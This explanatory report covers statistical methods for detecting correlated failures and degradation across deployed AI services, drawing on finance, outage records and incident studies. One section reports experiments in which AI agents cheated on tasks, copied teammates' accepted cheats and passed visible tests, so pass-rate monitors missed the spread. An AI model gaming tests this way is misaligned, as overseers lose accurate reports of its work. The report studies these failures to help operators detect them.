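The length of the window limits any measure of this kind. The 30 companies form 435 pairs, and even if their returns were independent, about 11 pairs would show a correlation stronger than 0.5 over 20 days by chance. A longer window would reduce the noise but delay the alarm. Even with a 20-day window, only half the data come from the new conditions ten trading days after a sudden change in the market.

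### A tight group inside a loose system

A spike may also be confined to a few of the systems, in which case an average over all of them would hardly move. In 2012 Luonan Chen, Kazuyuki Aihara and colleagues proposed a method for finding such a group, which they called a dynamical network biomarker. They wanted to detect the stage just before a disease suddenly gets worse, and they looked for a set of genes or proteins that meets three conditions at once:

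- correlations within the group rise sharply
- correlations between the group and everything else fall
- the members of the group fluctuate more than before

A single index multiplies the average standard deviation inside the group by the average correlation inside it, then divides by the average correlation with the outside. It rests on the idea that a disease is a new stable state of the body. As the body nears the switch to that state, a few of its variables lose their resistance to disturbance and start to fluctuate together. The same theory predicts critical slowing down.

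The average correlation across all pairs of services can barely change even when correlation rises sharply within a small group. Suppose an analyst monitors 100 AI services, ten of which depend on one search index that is starting to malfunction. Those ten account for 45 of the 4,950 pairs. If the correlation within the group jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the average over all pairs rises only from 0.1 to 0.107.

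The method only partly applies to AI. Looking for tightly correlated groups makes sense for shared dependencies, and an analyst with a list of which services use which provider could check each provider's customers as a group. Without such a list, the search creates false alarms, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten services from 100, and some of those groups will look tightly correlated in any week. The theory also assumes that the system drifts towards a tipping point, but many AI failures begin with a sudden change such as a faulty release.

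### The absorption ratio

Investors have a widely used measure of how closely a whole market moves together. Mark Kritzman, Yuanzhen Li, Sébastien Page and Roberto Rigobon proposed the absorption ratio in 2010. It rests on principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated series with a few uncorrelated combinations of them, ranked by how much of the variation each explains:

absorption ratio = (variance explained by the first n components) / (total variance of all N assets)

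For N assets with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the first principal component alone explains (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of the total variance. With ten assets, that is 28% if ρ is 0.2 and 73% if ρ is 0.7. A high ratio means one or two factors move nearly every asset, so a shock to any part of the market is likely to spread.

The level of the ratio describes a vulnerability. To obtain a warning, users look for a jump, which they measure by comparing the last two weeks or so with the past year:

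shift = (two-week average of the ratio − one-year average) / standard deviation over the year

Kritzman and colleagues reported that most of the largest falls in US share prices followed a jump in the absorption ratio. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the ratio jumped without a large fall afterwards.

In *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, Apps (2020) tested the ratio on ten European banks and insurers from the end of 2005 to June 2009. During the worst of the crisis, one component explained 70% to 80% of the variation in their returns, which would correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.67 to 0.78. But the ratio gave no early warning. This result isn't strictly comparable with that of Kritzman and colleagues, who used hundreds of US shares from 51 industries. The returns of ten large financial firms may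 have been so correlated from the start that the ratio had little room to rise. Apps also studied only one crisis.

### Volatility can raise correlation by itself

Correlation can also jump when the connection between two markets has not changed at all. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed how. Suppose that returns in one market, y, partly follow returns in another, x:

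y = α + βx + ε

If x becomes more volatile while β and the variance of ε stay the same, x accounts for a larger share of the movements in y, and the correlation between them rises. Forbes and Rigobon derived a correction:

ρ* = ρ / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ²))

Here ρ is the correlation measured in the turbulent period, δ is the proportional rise in the variance of x, and ρ* is what the correlation would have been at normal volatility.

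The effect is large. Rigobon (2016), in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, notes that variances commonly increase tenfold during a financial crisis that spreads between countries. A tenfold increase makes δ equal to 9, so two markets with a correlation of 0.4 in calm times would show a correlation of 0.81 in the crisis. The correction would bring it back to 0.4.

Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the crash of the Hong Kong stock market in October 1997. They tested 27 other markets for contagion, which they defined as a significant increase in correlation with Hong Kong after the crash. Without the correction they found contagion in 15 countries, and with it only in Italy. The correlation between Hong Kong and the Netherlands, for example, was 0.35 over the whole period and 0.74 in the month after the crash, which the correction lowered to 0.40. They also found almost no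 contagion after the Mexican crisis of 1994 or the US crash of 1987, and concluded that these markets had been closely linked all along.

The test was not very sensitive because it used only a month of data from the turmoil. For example, France's corrected correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.25 before the crash to 0.60 after it, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *'Some Contagion, some Interdependence'*, argue that the result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how much of a market's volatility is purely local. Local turmoil in Hong Kong makes Hong Kong's returns more volatile but weakens their correlation with returns elsewhere. A correction that assumes all the extra volatility could spread to other markets therefore lowers the measured correlation too much. With more plausible assumptions, they found contagion in at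 least five of 17 countries, whereas the existing tests could detect it in only one.

The absorption ratio has the same weakness. Rigobon, who helped invent the ratio, shows that the share of variance explained by the first component changes with volatility even when the links between markets stay fixed. In the example above, the first component of the two markets would explain 70% of their variance in calm times and 90% in the crisis. He concludes that no single technique solves the whole problem.

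This bias can be useful in an early-warning system. The rise from 0.4 to 0.81 follows the same arithmetic as the adaptation model, in which S grows and V does not. An economist should remove the bias when testing whether the links between markets have changed, but an operator might keep it to detect growth in a shared load. However, the operator could detect that growth sooner and more simply from the volatility of x, and would then have little need for the correlation.

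### Nineteen measures against the record

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, compared correlation measures with simpler ones. They collected 19 measures of systemic risk that other economists had proposed, many after the 2008 crisis, and calculated most of them for the 20 largest financial firms in the US, the UK and the euro area's biggest economies. They then tested how well each measure predicted bad quarters for industrial production. They did not try to predict financial crises themselves, which are too rare for such a test.

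The target was the 20th percentile of the next quarter's surprise in industrial production, which is the level that the surprise should fall below one time in five. Giglio and colleagues compared each forecast with the simplest alternative, the 20th percentile of past surprises. They scored the forecasts with:

improvement = 1 − (average loss with the measure) / (average loss with the historical percentile)

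The loss grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome and penalises misses on one side more heavily, so the best forecast is the percentile itself. A negative score means a forecaster would have done better by ignoring the measure.

The test was out of sample, so each forecast used only earlier data. These are some of the scores, in percent, with a dagger where the result is significant at the 5% level:

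| Measure | US, from 1976 | UK, from 1990 | Euro area, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption ratio | −8.9 | 0.4 | 6.3 † |
| Change in the absorption ratio | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Volatility of financial shares | 5.6 † | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| CatFin | 13.3 † | 4.9 † | 12.1 † |
| Combined index | 13.0 † | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| All measures in one regression | −36.9 | −24.3 | 2.5 |

The absorption ratio helped only in the euro area, where the test covered little more than a decade that included the 2008 crisis. The change in the ratio, the closest of the 19 measures to a correlation spike, did not help anywhere. The best measure was CatFin, which estimates the extreme losses that financial shares could suffer and is closely related to volatility. The volatility of bank shares was therefore a better guide to the economy than their correlation, as one would expect if correlation rises mainly because volatility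 does.

Giglio and colleagues also checked which measures tend to move first, by testing whether one measure's past values help predict another's. In the US, the absorption ratio led seven of the other measures and followed four. In the euro area, it led one and followed six.

Combining the measures helped if the method was selective. A regression that used all of them at once fitted past data very well but failed badly on new data. The combined index in the table gives more weight to measures that had predicted bad quarters before, and it did much better in the US. Giglio and colleagues describe its gains as significant in every region, but in their results the gains are significant only in the US.

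The tests may understate how well the measures warn of downturns. Increases in several of them predicted large interest rate cuts by the Federal Reserve, and if those cuts prevented some downturns, correct warnings would look like false alarms.

### The same trap in AI errors

For AI models, a shift towards harder inputs can do what volatility does for markets. Suppose that two models each err on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and that within each class they err independently. Only the share of hard inputs changes:

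| Share of hard inputs | Each model's error rate | Both err | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 10.8% | 5.0% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.16 |

When hard inputs go from 1% to 20% of traffic, perhaps because of a news event that is barely covered in either model's training data, the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.40 and a monitor would report a spike.

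The alarm would have some value, since joint errors become 19 times as common. But each model's own error rate rises sevenfold over the same interval, and an operator can measure that without comparing the models. The correlation also stops being informative as the share of hard inputs keeps growing. With 80% hard inputs, both models are wrong on a fifth of all traffic, but the correlation is back at 0.16, where it was when joint errors were rare.

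Forbes and Rigobon's correction is unreliable here. At 20% hard inputs it happens to work, reducing the correlation from 0.40 to 0.17. At 50% it reduces the correlation from 0.32 to 0.09, which would suggest that the models had become less alike. The formula assumes that the disturbance starts in one market, that the other market does not feed back into it, and that no hidden shock affects both. But hard inputs affect both models at once, as do most of the common causes that an AI monitor is supposed to find. Separate baselines for easy and hard inputs work better and bring the correlation to zero in every row of the table.

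### Spikes and slow growth

Correlation can also grow over years as systems come to resemble one another, which makes a sudden change harder to recognise. Stock markets show both slow growth and short-term rises. In a study of seven countries that Gorban and colleagues cite, the correlation of the other markets with the US market rose by an average of 0.36 between 1960 and 1990, and was about 0.12 higher in turbulent periods than in calm ones. An alarm set at a fixed level in 1960 would eventually have sounded all the time. Comparing current values with those of the past year, as users of the absorption ratio do, avoids this problem but does not detect slow growth.

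Correlation between AI models may also be rising, since leaderboard studies have found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same tendency in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market descriptions that varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the gap between price and value, removed that effect, and correlated the remaining variation in trades between models.

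More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether the two models shared a provider, explained 58% of the differences between pairs. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues then calculated what this implies for a crowd of N models:

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

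Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second, ρσ². In their data, the variance σ² of a single model was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance. Ten independent models would have removed 90%.

This evidence that models are growing more similar is suggestive but limited. The 21 pairs come from seven models, most of them small or no longer current. The remainders also include each model's response to price trends and analysts' views. That alone will make two competent models that respond sensibly to the same trend look more correlated than weak models that respond erratically.

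In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues tested whether such similarity does harm. They simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were copies of a single language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The more AI traders took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. Then they gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the signal of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error with only AI traders was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

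The traders were copies of the same model in both versions of the market. Their similarity helped when their information was good and did damage when it was bad, so an observer could not have predicted the effect by measuring similarity beforehand. Checking the shared commentary might have let the observer predict it.

A real increase in similarity between deployed systems would probably come in steps, because companies replace models on particular days. A step that coincides with a release and persists suggests that the systems themselves changed, while a rise that comes with higher error rates and fades when traffic returns to normal suggests a change in load. Ross and colleagues, like the leaderboard studies, compared different models instead of following the same deployments over time, so their results can't show whether correlation rises before a failure.

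To test that, researchers could send the same questions to the same deployed systems every day and compare the results with a record of updates and incidents. Harder questions would reveal a change in correlation sooner. If the questions resembled the traffic in the first row of the table, 1,000 of them would produce only two or three joint errors a day, and a change could go unnoticed for weeks. If each model got half of them wrong, 1,000 questions would produce about 250 joint errors even without correlation, and a rise in correlation from 0 to 0.1 would be noticeable within a day.

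## When does a cluster of failures point to a shared cause?

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down within 80 minutes of each other, and some users of Google's Gemini reported trouble too. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. The companies' status pages and statements, many of them collected in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), give this sequence:

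| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 | A routing error |
| Gemini | No outage announced | | |

These times are approximate. OpenAI logged its incident only at 14:58 and closed it at 16:55, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The three outages therefore overlapped for 34 minutes by one record and 78 minutes by the other.

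Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime on the day of the outages, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Many people had blamed a large cloud provider. One popular theory involved Microsoft's Azure region in the eastern US, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Azure's incident history.

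A shared cause is more plausible for Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, a site in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), which makes Grok, blamed its Memphis centre for the outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Claude's users received "overloaded" errors, which could result from losing a computing site but also from many other faults. Anthropic did not name a site or a supplier. In the days after the outages, no company linked its own to another's, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, though OpenAI has since added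 a write-up to its incident page.

ChatGPT may have failed independently or, as some users suggested, because people moved to it from Claude and Grok. If that move caused the failure, it was contagion, and the first two outages gave OpenAI more than an hour's warning. Data on ChatGPT's traffic between 13:23 and 14:43 could test this, but OpenAI has not released any.

### How surprising was the overlap?

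If four services are each impaired for a share p of the time, and independently, the chance that three or more are impaired at a given moment is:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

This comes to about one hour in 29 years if p is 1%, and about one hour a year if p is 3%. Tripling each service's downtime makes a triple overlap about 27 times as common because p is cubed.

Published figures for downtime differ by much more than a factor of three. OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days and Anthropic 99.4% for its Claude website. A looser measure is the time during which a company had any incident open on its status page. In January 2026 this was about 44.8 hours for OpenAI and 88.8 hours for Anthropic, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026). If Grok is impaired 1% of the time, which is only a guess, the two measures give these results:

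| Measure | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Claude or Anthropic | Expected overlap of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 90-day uptime | 0.36% | 0.6% | One hour in about 530 years |
| Hours with an open incident | 6.0% | 11.9% | One hour in about 19 months |

The measure has to match the event, so the second row fits an overlap noticed on status pages, which show open incidents. But most of those incidents are small, and this ChatGPT outage was large. IBTimes Australia reported that it drew more complaints on the tracking site Downdetector than any other in over a year. The right figure therefore lies somewhere between the two rows.

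Outages are more likely to overlap if they concentrate in busy hours. All three outages began on a Thursday morning in the US. If four services are each down 1% of the time but all their downtime falls in the busiest third of hours, three or more will be down together for about one hour every three years, instead of one hour every 29 years. The effect is stronger than for an overlap of two services because three raised probabilities are multiplied together instead of two.

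The number of services being watched also matters, because people would have been just as struck if three other AI services had failed together. An overlap of three or more is nearly 14 times as likely among eight services as among four.

If "together" is defined loosely, such as on the same day, services can often fail together by chance. OpenAI logged 60 incidents in the 65 days up to 3 September. International Business Times' *Claude Down?* reports that one tracker counted 79 Claude incidents in 90 days, and its *Grok Down?* reports that another counted 37 Grok outages in 90 days. If incidents happen randomly and independently, the chance that a service has at least one on a given day is 1 − e⁻ʳ, where r is its average number per day. That gives 60% for OpenAI, 58% for Claude and 34% for Grok, so all three would have an incident on the same day about one day in eight.

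The outages' start times are more informative. Anthropic had five major Claude incidents in January. At that rate, the chance of one starting within seven minutes before or after the start of a given Grok outage is about 1 in 640. The chance that OpenAI logs any incident during a Grok outage of 3 hours and 37 minutes is about 1 in 8. If we count only OpenAI outages as large as that day's, and assume they happen once a year, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,400. The link between Claude and Grok therefore deserves investigation, and the two also have a known connection through Memphis. The case for including ChatGPT depends on how much weight an analyst gives to the size of its outage.

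If Claude and Grok share a dependency, they should fail together again. Trackers recorded Grok disruptions on 22 and 29 September, and Claude had outages on both dates. If each service had incidents on only two days in the rest of that month, the chance of both having them on the same two days is about 1 in 350. But these lists leave out most incidents. With the fuller counts above, Claude and Grok would both have an incident on about one day in five by chance. Matching dates also don't show that the outages overlapped, and complaints about Grok may increase when Claude's users switch to it.

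### Complaints that follow the news

User complaints may prove little, as in Gemini's case. Downdetector collected about 500 reports about Gemini on 3 September, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 in the US for ChatGPT. CircleID found no matching Gemini event in Google's records. Google did note a fault affecting newly created access keys for developers, but described it as partial.

The 500 Gemini reports may reflect a real problem that Google did not announce, or extra load from people who had left the other services. They may also come from people who assumed that every chatbot was down. If one or two in every hundred people who complained about ChatGPT also complained about Gemini, that would account for all 500. News coverage can quickly prompt more such reports. At 15:07 UTC, nine minutes after OpenAI logged its incident, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*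 (Schoon, 2026) reported a widespread outage.

Complaints are still useful for detecting an outage quickly. On 29 September, Downdetector had more than 2,900 reports about Claude by 10:04 a.m. Eastern time, and Anthropic confirmed a problem at 10:21, according to TechRadar's *Claude is down for many* (2026). The errors had begun at about 10:00, so the complaints coincided with the outage and gave no advance warning.

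### The index of dispersion

A single striking day is hard to evaluate because people notice it only after the fact. Statisticians prefer to test a whole record of failures, and the simplest test compares counts from equal periods:

index of dispersion = (variance of the counts) / (mean of the counts)

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in each time interval follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean, is then close to 1. An index well above 1 means that failures cluster in time.

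Suppose that a group of services has these numbers of failures in ten successive weeks: 0, 1, 0, 0, 8, 7, 2, 1, 1, 0. The test takes four steps:

1. The mean is 20/10, or 2 failures a week.
2. The squared differences from the mean add up to 80, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of weeks) gives a variance of 8.9.
3. The index is 8.9/2, or 4.4.
4. With ten periods, chance alone pushes the index above 1.9 only about 5% of the time, so these failures are clustered.

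For example, OpenAI's incident list has 36 incidents for July 2026 and 19 for August. The mean is 27.5 and the variance is 144.5, so the index of dispersion is 5.3. A constant rate would produce a gap this large in only about 2% of such pairs of months. Something changed between July and August, but it could have been the reliability of the service, the number of users or how the company logs incidents.

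The index ignores the order of the counts, so it would be the same if the weeks with eight and seven failures had been months apart. The index also depends on the length of the periods. A fault that causes one failure a day for two weeks might be invisible in daily counts, which would rarely exceed one, but clear in two-week counts.

### The scan statistic

An analyst who monitors failures continuously has to judge whether the latest burst is unusual. The scan statistic, which is the largest number of failures in any window of a fixed length, such as seven days, can help. The analyst compares it with the largest number that chance would produce in any window of that length over the same record.

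An analyst who picks out the worst week of outages and tests it as if it had been chosen beforehand will raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider had 12 major outages last year, four of them within seven days. If outages fall at random, the chance that a particular week, chosen beforehand, contains four or more of the 12 is about 1 in 17,000. The chance that some seven-day window in the year contains four or more is about 1 in 90. If the analyst watches 20 providers with 12 outages each, the chance that at least one of them has such a week is about 1 in 5.

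The time window should match the suspected cause. A few minutes would suit the loss of a computing site, while a week would suit a faulty release that companies adopt at different times. Trying many window lengths and reporting the most striking result brings back the same problem, unless the analyst runs the same search on simulated records and compares the results. The simulated records can also place more failures in busy hours, such as weekday mornings, so that an ordinary rush does not count as a cluster.

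### Self-exciting processes

In a self-exciting process, each failure temporarily raises the chance of further failures. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The expected rate of failures at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + n × Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier failures, at times tᵢ. The function g describes how the extra risk fades with time, and its total is 1. The branching ratio, n, is the mean number of failures that each failure triggers directly.

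A first failure triggers n others on average. Those trigger n² more, which trigger n³, and so on. If n is below 1, the average total is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

As n approaches 1, each generation is almost as large as the one before, so the cascade takes a long time to die out. The tenth generation averages 0.001 failures when n is 0.5 and 0.35 when n is 0.9. If n is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, although in practice a cascade runs out of systems to reach. Nagaraj and Lee's model of agent fleets has a similar threshold between failures that die out and failures that can spread.

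The table assumes that the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution:

| Branching ratio | Average failures per cascade | Standard deviation | Cascades that stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 37% |

Even when each failure directly triggers an average of n = 0.99 further failures, more than a third of cascades end after the first failure. A run of small, isolated failures is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe. A rise in n would be a useful warning because it increases the average size of cascades before a large one happens. An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles that average.

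Estimating n is difficult, however, because a varying background rate looks like triggering. When analysts count failures over periods much longer than a cascade, a self-exciting process with a constant background rate has an index of dispersion of 1/(1 − n)². Suppose that no failure triggers any other, but failures average one in quiet weeks and seven in busy weeks, which are equally common. The mean count is 4 and the variance is 13 (4 from chance and 9 from the changing rate), so the index, which is the variance divided by the mean, is 3.25. An analyst who assumed a constant background rate would conclude that n was 0.45, when its true value is zero.

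The three tests can therefore show that failures cluster more than expected under a stated baseline, but none can establish a shared cause by itself. To find out why the failures cluster, an investigator needs other information, such as which systems share a supplier, which failed first, and what the engineers found.

### Four outages in one week

OpenAI's write-ups of four outages in July 2026 provide that kind of information:

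- On 19 July, a database that supports an identity service became unavailable in one region during cloud maintenance. The remaining databases could not handle the load, OpenAI reported.
- On 21 July, an infrastructure provider carried out unintended maintenance, which affected a database behind the identity services and reduced its backup capacity. According to OpenAI (2026), restarts of the database then stopped some people from logging in during two separate periods.
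- On 23 July, network maintenance at an infrastructure provider failed and disrupted traffic in one region. After a first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic caused a second wave of disruption, as OpenAI (2026) describes.
- On 25 July, a configuration update inside OpenAI stopped a service from retrieving user data. Engineers reversed it, but a separate bug in the deployment system led to a second period of errors, according to OpenAI.

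The first three outages share a type of cause, maintenance on outside infrastructure, and the first two also share a weak point. The outage on 19 July showed that the identity databases had too little spare capacity, and two days later they lost capacity again. An engineer who grouped incidents by mechanism could have treated the 19 July outage as a warning, although two days may not have been enough to fix the problem. Nothing in the first three outages pointed to the faulty update on 25 July.

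Errors came in six waves across 21, 23 and 25 July, and the write-ups give a different reason for each second wave: a repeated restart, an automatic defence and an unrelated bug. The second wave on 23 July is a clear case of one failure triggering another, with a safety measure as the trigger. Someone who counted the waves without checking their causes might estimate a high branching ratio.

Four outages in a week also look less remarkable given that OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July, or about eight a week. The week stands out only if we count outages serious enough to deserve an explanation. Testing whether four of those in a week is unusual would require a list of every such outage over a longer period.

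Companies can also repeat a mistake even when no fault persists from one failure to the next. In another outage, according to OpenAI, a change to its traffic routing overloaded a small part of its capacity by sending it far more traffic than intended. ChatGPT's outage on 3 September also began with a routing error. The resemblance may mean that routing changes need better safeguards, or only that the term "routing error" covers many different faults.

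### Recurrence and co-occurrence in larger records

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, studied eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that failures followed strong weekly and monthly cycles, so failures would appear to cluster every week if compared with a constant-rate baseline. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI also isolated failures better, so a failure in one of its services was less likely to coincide with a failure in another.

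Simultaneous failures are easiest to explain when they affect products of the same company. On 3 September, a fault at Anthropic affected its website, developer interface, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. An analyst who counts these as four failures will find a cluster in almost every incident. Treating each company as one system avoids these false clusters, but it also hides any improvement in how well a company isolates its products.

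*Enhancing Reliability in AI Inference Services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 high-severity incidents in language model services at a large cloud provider. Automatic monitors detected about 74% of them. About 60% of the incidents were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those engine failures were timeouts. If 60% of incidents belong to one category, two unrelated incidents will both belong to it about 36% of the time, so a match in that category is weak evidence of a shared cause.

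Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed four years of incidents at a leading provider. They count poor output among the problems that distinguish generative AI services from ordinary cloud services. Public outage lists tend to miss this problem because a service can return bad answers without an error message.

These studies support the idea that similar failures recur, but they are of little help in estimating how likely several companies are to fail together. That estimate needs a long record with one definition of failure and exact start times for every company. Public data fall far short of this, as the three companies' accounts of 3 September show.

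### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's controlled experiments on cheating provide much better evidence of contagion. The 17 preregistered experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating on new tasks.

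In the first round after the planted cheat, about 28 of the network's 256 agents cheated. At the rate seen among agents with nothing to copy, only one or two would have. A monitor that counted cheats could therefore have raised an alarm in that round, with almost no risk that the excess was due to chance. Over the next three rounds, the number of cheats grew by about 40% a round.

This warning works only if the operator can recognise a cheat. The cheats in these experiments passed the visible test, so an operator who tracked only the pass rate would have seen good results while the problem spread. The warning also comes three rounds of work ahead, and software agents may complete those rounds quickly, so an operator would probably need an automatic response, such as preventing agents from reading one another's work until someone has checked it.

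A more specific test than counting is to compare how often agents cheat when they have a cheating neighbour and when they don't, as Vaid did in the networks. An operator who knows which agents read each other's work can make the same comparison in a deployed fleet. A large gap suggests contagion, while a common cause that reaches every agent should raise cheating about equally in both groups. But agents that work together in real fleets often have the same instructions and tasks, which could produce a gap without any copying. The operator could tell the two explanations apart by randomly changing which agents see which work.

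The evidence applies to agents that can see each other's work. Chatbots that serve separate customers can't, so failures could spread between them only through traffic, shared suppliers or training data.

### False clusters in incident databases

Incident databases, a natural place to look for clusters, record reports of failures rather than the failures themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and adds AI-written summaries. It has two entries for what is evidently the outage of 3 September. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) includes Gemini among the services and states that the companies confirmed the disruptions, although Google confirmed no such outage. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) dates the event to 3 June 2024 and mentions a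 possible link to Azure. An analyst who trusted both summaries would count two simultaneous outages, 27 months apart, and might conclude that they recur.

Inconsistent dates can also make one outage look like two. TechRadar's report on Claude's 29 September outage dates it to 20 September, but the incident history that International Business Times reviewed has no entry for the 20th. Time zones can have the same effect. Hindustan Times' *Claude down update* describes a Claude outage on 21 September, probably the one Anthropic's history lists under 22 September. It began at 17:50 in California, when it was already the next day in UTC.

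Sources also disagree about what counts as a failure. Grok's outage on 3 September lasted 3 hours and 37 minutes according to SpaceXAI's records, but about 14 hours according to the tracker Instatus. One monitor reported 92.07% uptime for Claude over 30 days, while Anthropic had published 99.4% for its website over 90 days. According to IsDown, xAI reported no incidents in January 2026. If a database switches from official notices to an outside tracker, or adds a tracker halfway through, the number of recorded failures will jump even if reliability has not changed.

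Public attention also creates clusters. After a dramatic outage, journalists report smaller ones they would have ignored a month earlier, and readers submit older cases. If the chance that a failure gets reported rises from 10% to 40%, the database will contain four times as many failures even if the underlying rate stays the same. The extra reports may also use the first story's vocabulary, which would make the failures look more alike than they were.

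An analyst can remove some of these errors by merging entries that describe the same event, converting all times to UTC, and counting failures by when they began instead of when someone reported them. It also helps to keep the set of sources fixed and to check a comparison group that the suspected cause could not have affected. If reports about Memphis-based services double after an outage there, and reports about services with no connection to Memphis also double, greater attention is the more likely explanation. Legal duties to report incidents would make the counts steadier in the long run but would also produce a jump when they took effect.

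## How can we tell that several deployed systems are getting worse together?

When a model starts to give worse answers, the software that called it usually gets no error message and passes the answers on. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 AI incidents from public records such as court papers and post-mortems. He counted 53% as silent, meaning that people found them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. The sample is small and leaves out silent failures that nobody has found yet.

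An observer who suspects that several systems are getting worse together has to show that each one really got worse and that the declines coincide more closely than they would by chance.

### How quality falls without an error message

Customers' software sends its requests to an address called an endpoint. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update models, safety policies and serving software without changing the endpoint, and customers may then see lower accuracy, more refusals, or output that their own programs can't read. A bug in the serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers, can make an unchanged model perform worse.

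A company can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each user's request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

Quality can fall even when nobody changes the system, because users start to ask different things. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the test period, using GPT-4o as the judge. The older the training prompts, the more often the models trained on them lost. Such drift could affect many companies' systems at once, since their users read the same news.

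### Three bugs at Anthropic

The most detailed public account of silent degradation is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025:

| Bug | Began | Claude models affected | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
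| Misconfigured servers sometimes inserted foreign characters or broke the syntax of code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in a compiler | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%. Users who had been sent to a wrong server were likely to be sent there again on their next request, so some had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

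Complaints began in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The compiler fault was erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

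A rough calculation shows why the early stage was hard to detect. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% when requests go to the wrong server. If the error affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.32 points, and a test needs about 62,500 questions for that drop to equal two standard errors. If it affects 16%, accuracy falls by 6.4 points, and about 160 questions are enough.

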